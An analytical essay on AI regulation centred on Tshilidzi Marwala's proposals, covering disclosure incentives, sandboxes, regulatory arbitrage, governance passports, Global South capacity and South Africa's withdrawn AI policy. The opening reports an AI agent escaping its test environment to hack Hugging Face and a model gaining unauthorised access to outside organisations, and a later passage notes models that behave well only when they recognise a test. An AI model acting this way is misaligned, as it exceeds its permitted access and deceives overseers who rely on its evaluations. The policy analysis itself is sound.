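The EU AI Office's first known requests for information show why it needs more than voluntary disclosure. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab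 incidents* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

### Lessons from bank regulation

Marwala cites financial regulation as a precedent because disclosure requirements and stress tests push banks to reveal risks. But banking also shows how regulated firms can benefit from the measurements they supply. The Basel II rules of 2007 let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own supervisor-approved models. A bank with a lower estimate needed less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

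German banks moved their loans to this system in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could compare estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Banks reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate determined their capital requirement than when it did not, and the gap was widest where they gained most from it. They charged similar or higher interest on the loans with lower estimates, which suggests that they knew the real risk. Required capital would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates.

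Outright lying does not seem to explain this, because estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, and the underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform. AI developers could likewise gradually come to favour tests that make their systems look good, without anyone deciding to deceive the regulator. The study does not directly test Marwala's rule, because supervisors approved the banks' models rather than picking the strictest from a menu.

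Giving the regulator every internal test can backfire, as Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) show in *Regulating a Model*. In their example, a bank can invest $1 in a project whose value depends on which of four equally likely situations holds. The project is expected to lose $0.80 in one situation, lose $0.20 in each of two others, and gain $0.60 in the fourth. The bank's shareholders would also profit in one of the situations with a $0.20 loss, because creditors would bear much of that loss.

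The bank can commission a detailed study, which identifies the situation, or a rough one, which reveals only whether that situation is the worst one. If the regulator sees everything, it will permit investment after a detailed study only in the one profitable situation. After a rough study, it will permit investment in three situations, because those three are profitable on average, so the bank commissions only the rough study. If the regulator agrees to see only the rough study, the bank commissions both and uses the detailed one to avoid a bad investment. This raises the expected surplus for shareholders and creditors together from $0.05 to $0.10.

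The result depends on the bank's finances. If the bank in the same example has less debt, full monitoring works best. Still, a developer who expects the regulator to read every internal test has a reason not to look for flaws. Compulsory tests reduce that problem because the developer can't avoid learning their results.

A regulator might also rely less on disclosure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a scheme in which developers pay to enter the market and earn the money back according to how their systems perform on the regulator's evidence. Ideally, developers whose systems break the rules stay out because they expect a loss, and the rest enter because they expect a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme that achieves this exists only if no random mixture of rule-breaking systems counts as following the rules (with a further technical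 condition).

Suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy for both men and women. One system scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that picks between them at random for each user scores 82.5% for both groups and passes, even though every user gets a system that failed. If the regulator designs the scheme to exclude all such mixtures, it also excludes a single system that scores 82% for both groups. Checklists on which a developer must pass every item typically have this problem, and Marwala's many aims for AI would naturally lead to such a checklist.

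### Learning systems and sandboxes

Marwala later qualified his faith in incentives. In an August 2026 article for United Nations University, *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, he discusses incentive compatibility, which means that a rule makes telling the truth the best choice for each participant. He writes that learning systems complicate this guarantee because they can adopt unforeseen strategies. For example, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices steady without any agreement between the firms that use them.

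This affects even an honest developer. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, test A may catch far fewer than 90% of flaws, and no disclosure by the company would reveal that. Marwala's safeguards include continuous auditing and cryptographic verification, the second of which could confirm that the model in use is the one the regulator tested, but not that the test was good. For automated market systems at national or continental scale in Africa, he also wants a compulsory stress test before launch and a named regulator with the power to withdraw the system. These requirements improve on the cutter-chooser rule because the developer doesn't set the options and a failure in use has consequences.

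His March article on cake-cutting also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try a new system on real users under a regulator's supervision. A developer applies to test a specific use, the regulator watches for problems such as bias or security holes, and the system then goes on general sale. The developer is open about how its algorithms work and in exchange gets limited legal protection and direct contact with policymakers, who can use what they learn in future laws.

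Sandboxes suit systems whose faults become visible only in use, such as a tutoring program that confuses some pupils. They are less useful for catching companies that hide serious flaws, because participation is voluntary. They are also a poor place to discover irreversible harms, because the users are real. Each EU country should have at least one sandbox by August 2027. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that providers will practise "sandbox arbitrage", choosing whichever sandbox suits them best.

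### Do AI companies move to escape rules?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, another March 2026 article, published by United Nations University, Marwala traces the problem to three layers of rules that fit together badly. International bodies such as the UN and the G20 agree on principles that they mostly cannot enforce. National laws are binding but differ. The EU has a comprehensive act, the United States takes a more flexible approach, and China uses state oversight. Industry, the third layer, in which he includes standards organisations such as ISO, moves fastest, and he writes that a safety protocol at a major laboratory can change global practice sooner than a treaty.

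A race to the bottom could develop if one country required costly stress tests and another did not. A developer might move, or threaten to. The strict country would lose investment but still bear some of the risk, because people there could use a model trained abroad. Its government might then relax the tests to win the business back, which would give the other country a reason to relax its own rules further.

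Marwala names no AI company that has moved for this reason, and the evidence is thin. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but OpenAI is not neutral, because it would have to follow the rules. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains why issuers of new crypto tokens, a more mobile business, might have turned to Europe when US enforcement tightened in 2017. They could sell from anywhere and could probably move easily. An AI developer can also serve a finished model from almost anywhere, but its researchers and data centres would be much harder to move.

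Moving also does little for a company that wants to keep its customers in the strict country. The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or whose system affects people there, as the law firm Werksmans explains. A developer that leaves Paris for Dubai must still comply to sell in Paris. If building one version to the strictest standard costs less than building two, the company may follow EU rules everywhere, which legal scholars call the Brussels effect. The effect should be stronger for rules about training than for rules about features that the company can switch off country by country, because training a large model twice is expensive. Arbitrage is therefore most plausible where the strict country can't use access to its market as leverage, as with risky experiments before release or products sold only in countries with weak rules.

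The fear of losing business can weaken rules even if no company relocates. Marwala's article described the AI Act as moving into its "high-risk implementation phase". The EU has since postponed most of that phase through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

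Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the amendment was about protecting Europe's competitiveness, and argues that the EU only gained time. This is at least consistent with a race to the bottom. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also points to unfinished technical standards as a more mundane cause.

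### Standards, mutual recognition and governance passports

Marwala considers a single global AI regulator unlikely, because governments will not give up control of such an important technology. He instead proposes regulatory interoperability, which would let different countries' rules work together. Countries would recognise one another's core safety standards, align their laws with international technical standards, and require developers to keep auditable records called "governance passports".

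Aligning law with technical standards would help countries that have few regulators, since they could adopt a standard without writing their own. But standards can take years to produce. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In this case the formal standards took longer than the law, which complicates Marwala's claim that industry and standards move fastest. A standards body is slower than a laboratory changing its own protocol because it has to get many parties to agree. Lawmakers who rely on standards therefore need an interim rule until the standards are published.

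Mutual recognition would mainly help small companies. If ten countries each required a €200,000 audit, a start-up would pay €2 million to sell in all of them, but only €200,000 if they accepted one another's audits. Marwala observes that large firms can afford lawyers for many sets of rules and small ones often cannot, so fragmentation strengthens dominant firms. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, also warns of growing fragmentation.

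Companies could take their systems to the most lenient certifier, just as providers might with sandboxes. Arbitrage would then affect where companies get certified instead of where they work, and a lenient certificate would weaken protection in every country that accepted it. To prevent this, the participating countries need a common minimum standard and a body to check the certifiers. The National University of Singapore's *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an international AI agency that might do that job. The agency would support common standards for safety testing without licensing every model, so it could fit alongside Marwala's scheme.

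A rule that countries agree on can still be a bad one. Marwala cites the Basel Accords as a model of partial convergence in financial regulation, but the German banks underreported their risks under Basel II.

The passports would record how a developer trained, tested, evaluated and monitored a model, and governments would require them for market access. This requirement would have force because a company that refused would lose its customers. A passport could also spare developers from answering the same questions in every country. But the developer supplies most of the contents, so concealment is as much a problem here as in the cutter-chooser rule. Auditors would need the power to run their own tests, and they would need to recheck the passport whenever the developer changed the model.

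Passports have another limit, which follows from a distinction Marwala draws in *The Algorithmic Architecture of Peace*, his April 2026 article for United Nations University. Micro-governance is the oversight of individual algorithms, while macro-governance deals with their combined effects on markets, institutions and countries. Ten shops could each use a pricing algorithm with a flawless passport, and together the algorithms could still keep prices high. To detect that, a regulator would have to monitor the market as well as inspect the algorithms.

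## Inequality and the Global South's part in making AI rules

Monitoring a whole market takes trained staff, data and computing power, and many governments are short of all three. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, his October 2026 article for United Nations University, Marwala writes that a handful of companies and governments hold most of the influence over AI, but people everywhere live with its effects. Silicon Valley companies shape what AI can do, and European Union regulators increasingly set the rules for it.

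Countries that import their AI models, computing power and data systems depend on decisions made abroad. Internet access doesn't end this dependence, because a farmer in Malawi with a fast connection still uses a model that someone else trained and can withdraw. Marwala says such countries face a challenge of AI sovereignty, meaning a society's technical, institutional and legal capacity to make its own choices about AI. He concludes that the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) should build AI infrastructure, produce knowledge and govern AI's consequences as well as use the technology.

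Marwala's own example of Brussels complicates that conclusion. The EU uses access to its market to regulate models that American companies built, so a government can govern a technology without building it. A small country has far less bargaining power, so for most of the Global South the argument supports joint rules, backed by a joint market, more directly than national AI models. Building some AI at home would still train people who can judge what foreign companies tell them.

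Marwala proposes four principles for international governance:

- **Inclusion:** governments, researchers, businesses, civil society, workers and local communities all help set priorities and judge risks.
- **Adaptability:** regulators keep reassessing the technology and learning from experience, instead of leaving a framework unchanged for decades.
- **Evidence:** independent scientific evaluation guides policy, in place of both hype and exaggerated fear.
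- **International coordination:** countries share safeguards for human rights and accountability but keep room for different development priorities.

Inclusion and coordination can make AI rules slower to adapt, because more parties must approve each change. Marwala proposes that countries share principles and interoperable safeguards without having to adopt identical rules. Each country could then revise its details without reopening the whole agreement.

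### Data, computing power and energy

Models trained mostly on data from wealthy societies may work badly elsewhere. Marwala mentions farming systems that handle tropical conditions poorly and medical models that work better for some populations than others. As with the hospital's patients, developers can catch such failures by measuring accuracy separately for each group or region.

In his *ICEGOV Keynote* (2024), given at a conference on electronic governance, Marwala described his own work on AI systems that struggled with Ju/'hoansi, a San language of southern Africa with tens of thousands of speakers. Companies have little reason to serve so few people, so better data for them will probably need public money. In *AI: A Ladder To Progress Or A Trap Of Division?*, he proposes regional hubs where countries would develop datasets together, and says public funds for AI should go to open,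 auditable systems.

Personal data raise a separate problem of control. Marwala writes that companies often collect and profit from people's information without giving them any real say. For example, a foreign company might train a diagnostic model on scans from a country's hospitals and then sell the model back to them. Patients may benefit, but the hospitals have supplied part of the product for nothing and have no influence over its price. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, presents the same data as a bargaining asset and suggests that African countries set up robust data frameworks to attract partnerships with large technology companies. If a country bargains alone, the company may go to its neighbour instead, which is a reason to agree on terms regionally.

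Africa's shortage of computing power is easier to measure. GeekWire (2026) reports that researchers and developers there have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for work on local-language data. That is less than one chip for every 1.5 million people. GeekWire gives no source for the count, which presumably leaves out chips that Africans rent abroad. But Tombe and Kilungu (2026) also describe a shortage in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. They put Africa's share of the world's data centres at 2%, while the continent has about 18% of the world's people.

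By a rough calculation, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place could train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in two or three days. Nobody could use them that way if they were spread across universities in a dozen countries. Africa could therefore gain a good deal from pooling its chips, although it would need vastly more of them to match the leading laboratories.

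To show that the digital divide persists, Marwala cites a finding by UNICEF and the ITU that about two-thirds of school-age children have no internet access at home. He uses the present tense, but the figure comes from UNICEF's *Two thirds of the world’s school-age children have no internet access* (2020), so it is almost six years old and may not be accurate now. At the time, nearly 9 in 10 children in high-income countries had a connection at home, compared with fewer than 1 in 20 in low-income countries, and a gap that wide is unlikely to have closed since.

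Marwala's energy figure is more current. He cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. This is the base case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, which also gives three other scenarios because efficiency, demand and energy bottlenecks are uncertain. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects a rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. That total covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

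Marwala's claim about who bears AI's environmental burden has less support. He writes that the communities that gain least from AI may bear much of the burden of its infrastructure. GeekWire reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told an audience that this burden falls disproportionately on low-income countries. Neither man gives a measurement. Africa has 2% of the world's data centres, so it probably bears little of their direct demand for power and cooling water. Its burden is more likely to come from mining, electronic waste and climate change. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, so their share of the climate burden would be small but not negligible.

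Sovereignty and sustainability can also conflict. The data centres that Marwala wants African countries to build would need electricity and water, sometimes in places where households are short of both. This is a balancing problem in his sense, and the people who live near a proposed site should have a say before a ministry decides how much weight to give each goal.

### Data flows across borders

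Marwala's views on where data should be kept have shifted. In August 2023 he argued, in *Data Is the Lifeblood of the Global Economy*, that data localisation, a legal duty to keep data inside a country, raises costs, slows innovation and hurts small businesses, which can't easily pay for local storage. He called for a global treaty on free data flows and for matching protocols from the African Union (AU). In a lecture that October, he said that data on climate and sustainable development in particular must move freely, according to Tammik (2023), in *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*. For example, the Zambezi carries rain from Zambia to Mozambique, so a flood forecaster in Mozambique needs measurements from both countries.

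The same month, *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) made ten recommendations, including common data protection standards, mutual recognition and strong encryption. Two others are to "promote data localization" and to ease the flow of data needed for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, although the brief warns that localisation can harm markets and split the internet into national territories.

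The recommendations are compatible if the rules vary with the type of data. For example, rainfall records could cross borders freely, while patients' records could leave the country only under strict conditions, if at all. The brief suggests something similar when it asks governments to consider how sensitive data are and what they are for. It also describes the EU's approach, which allows personal data to go to countries with equivalent protection. This still disadvantages a country that cannot afford an effective data protection authority, because its companies may have trouble receiving European data.

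By June 2025 Marwala was placing more emphasis on local storage. In *A Call to Action on AI and the Future of Economic Governance*, an appeal to African governments, he wrote that most of Africa's data is sent to servers abroad, which raises costs and exposes people's privacy. He described investment in local data centres as a matter of sovereignty. This is consistent with his earlier view, because a government can support a local data centre without forbidding firms to use a foreign one. But a local data centre provides less sovereignty than he suggests if a foreign company owns the chips and controls the software, because that company can still raise its prices or end the service.

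### African and UN institutions

The June 2025 article describes an "AI governance paradox" in which the countries with the most to gain from AI often face the highest barriers to using it well. As evidence, Marwala cites a forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.2 trillion, or about 8%, going to Africa, Oceania and parts of Asia. He blames gaps in infrastructure, policy and trust. The small share alone can't show that these countries face higher barriers, since small economies would get a small part of the total even if AI raised every country's output by the same percentage. A better test would compare each economy's gain with its size.

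Marwala asks African governments to create good conditions for AI, businesses to invest in locally useful systems, and universities and civil society to hold both accountable. He also wants the continent to coordinate. The African Union already had a plan for this, the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which it approved in July 2024. The strategy calls for member states to write compatible national strategies, cooperate across borders and set up independent bodies that can enforce the rules. Tombe and Kilungu found that no such body existed as of May 2026. Kenya had a task force and Zambia a national council, for example, but these belonged to the governments they might need to investigate.

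In a 2024 keynote, Marwala welcomed the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states had adopted the week before. He praised its commitments to close the digital divide and base AI on human rights, and said the Global South must be an active innovator as well as a consumer. The Compact also calls for representative datasets, affordable computing and AI that suits local languages, which would address several of the inequalities he describes. But Tombe and Kilungu write that the UN has created no mechanism to organise this cooperation. Companies have filled part of the gap. Google funds a hub that aims to bring AI to more than 40 African languages, which helps their speakers but leaves them dependent on Google's continued support.

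The Compact led to two new UN bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, chaired by the journalist Maria Ressa and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It has only two members each from the United States and China. GeekWire counts seven members from Africa, while Tombe and Kilungu count eight. Either count makes Africa's share of the seats close to its share of the world's population. The panel's first report was due in July 2026. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It opened on 6 July 2026, as Davison (2026) reported in *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*.

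The panel matches Marwala's principle of evidence, and the Dialogue matches his principles of inclusion and coordination. Neither gives African governments power over the companies that build the leading models. Gill calls AI governance a "sovereign decision" and says the UN will not tell countries how to regulate. Four days before the Dialogue opened, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum on advanced AI. His proposal did not mention the UN, according to an opinion article that the National University of Singapore republished. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that without international cooperation, AI could widen global inequality, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

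### National capacity or a seat at the table

Tombe and Kilungu consider global governance necessary but insufficient, because AI's harms occur locally and only national institutions can enforce the rules there. They illustrate this with Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024. Activists built a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause. Networks of accounts, many of them new, spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images, some of which falsely suggested Russian involvement. The government also shut down the internet. An independent Kenyan regulator or court might have helped the protesters, but a more representative UN panel would not have.

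The Kenyan case also shows a danger in AI sovereignty. Marwala defines this sovereignty as a capacity of societies, but governments would control much of the infrastructure, and a government that owns the data centres can use them against its critics. Money for national computing should therefore come with independent oversight, as intended in the AU strategy.

Marwala also wants strong national institutions, so he and the Stimson paper differ mainly in emphasis. The difference matters when skilled people are scarce. A ministry with five officials who understand AI has to decide how many to send to Geneva and how many to keep at home to examine the systems its hospitals are buying. The Stimson paper's argument implies that most should stay, and sharing negotiators through the AU would make that easier.

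Some countries gain influence without a global body. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", which have technical strengths of their own and ties to both the United States and China. Outsiders cannot fully verify how an AI model works, so they rely on audits and certificates, and a country that both sides trust can help supply them. Tran describes a different strategy in each of three countries:

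- South Korea delays choosing sides. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, and it won temporary American waivers that let its companies keep supplying US equipment to their factories in China.
- Singapore cooperates with different powers on different issues. Much of the region's data passes through its undersea cables and data centres, which gives its audit and certification rules influence beyond its borders.
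- India reframes the debate. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

Most African countries have nothing comparable to South Korea's chips or Singapore's cables. India's approach depends more on diplomacy and would be easier for a group of African states to copy, although rewording a summit declaration is much easier than changing what companies do. Tran's three cases are a selective sample, and the paper does not claim that a country's position directly produces influence. Even South Korea's position is fragile. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers.

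Small states cannot achieve full independence in AI. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. South Korea's 100-trillion-won growth fund, which supports its sovereign AI strategy, is worth roughly $70 billion.

Size matters even for basic services, as an invented example shows. Suppose a data centre costs $20 million a year, and a local firm can rent the same service abroad for $50,000. The data centre needs 400 customers to match that price. A country with 100 such firms would have to charge each of them $200,000 or spend $15 million a year on subsidies. If five countries of that size share the centre, the price falls to $40,000. But they can share it only if their laws let data cross their borders, so strict data localisation would make this kind of sovereignty unaffordable.

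Marwala defines sovereignty as the capacity to make meaningful choices, which allows for cheaper measures. A government can insist on contracts that let it change suppliers and keep its data. It can also use open models, which it can download and keep even if the developer abandons them. Tran estimates that these models lag proprietary ones by five to twelve months, which many schools and clinics could tolerate. The ITU report also includes the view that Africans care less about where a technology comes from than about whether it improves their lives. That is a sensible way to choose a translation tool, but it is riskier for a tax or health system that a country could not run without its foreign supplier.

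### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

Even these cheaper measures need a competent administration. In April 2026 South Africa, one of the continent's better-resourced states, published a draft national AI policy for public comment. News24 discovered that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, as ITWeb reported in *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Sixteen days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft. He said the most likely explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

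The new draft is due to go to the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The mistake has therefore delayed the policy by at least eleven months. In late November, officials working on the new draft told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

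Meanwhile, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa used the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September to call for greater oversight of AI, as SAnews reported in *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He could try to influence global rules there even though his government still had no AI policy, which supports Tombe and Kilungu's emphasis on national institutions.

To prevent the failure, the department needed someone with the time and responsibility to look up the sources. The shortages that Marwala stresses had little to do with it. More chips would not have helped, and checking a reference list does not require the African expertise in learning theory that he called for in November 2025. South African journalists did look up the sources, and they found the problem while the public could still comment on the draft.
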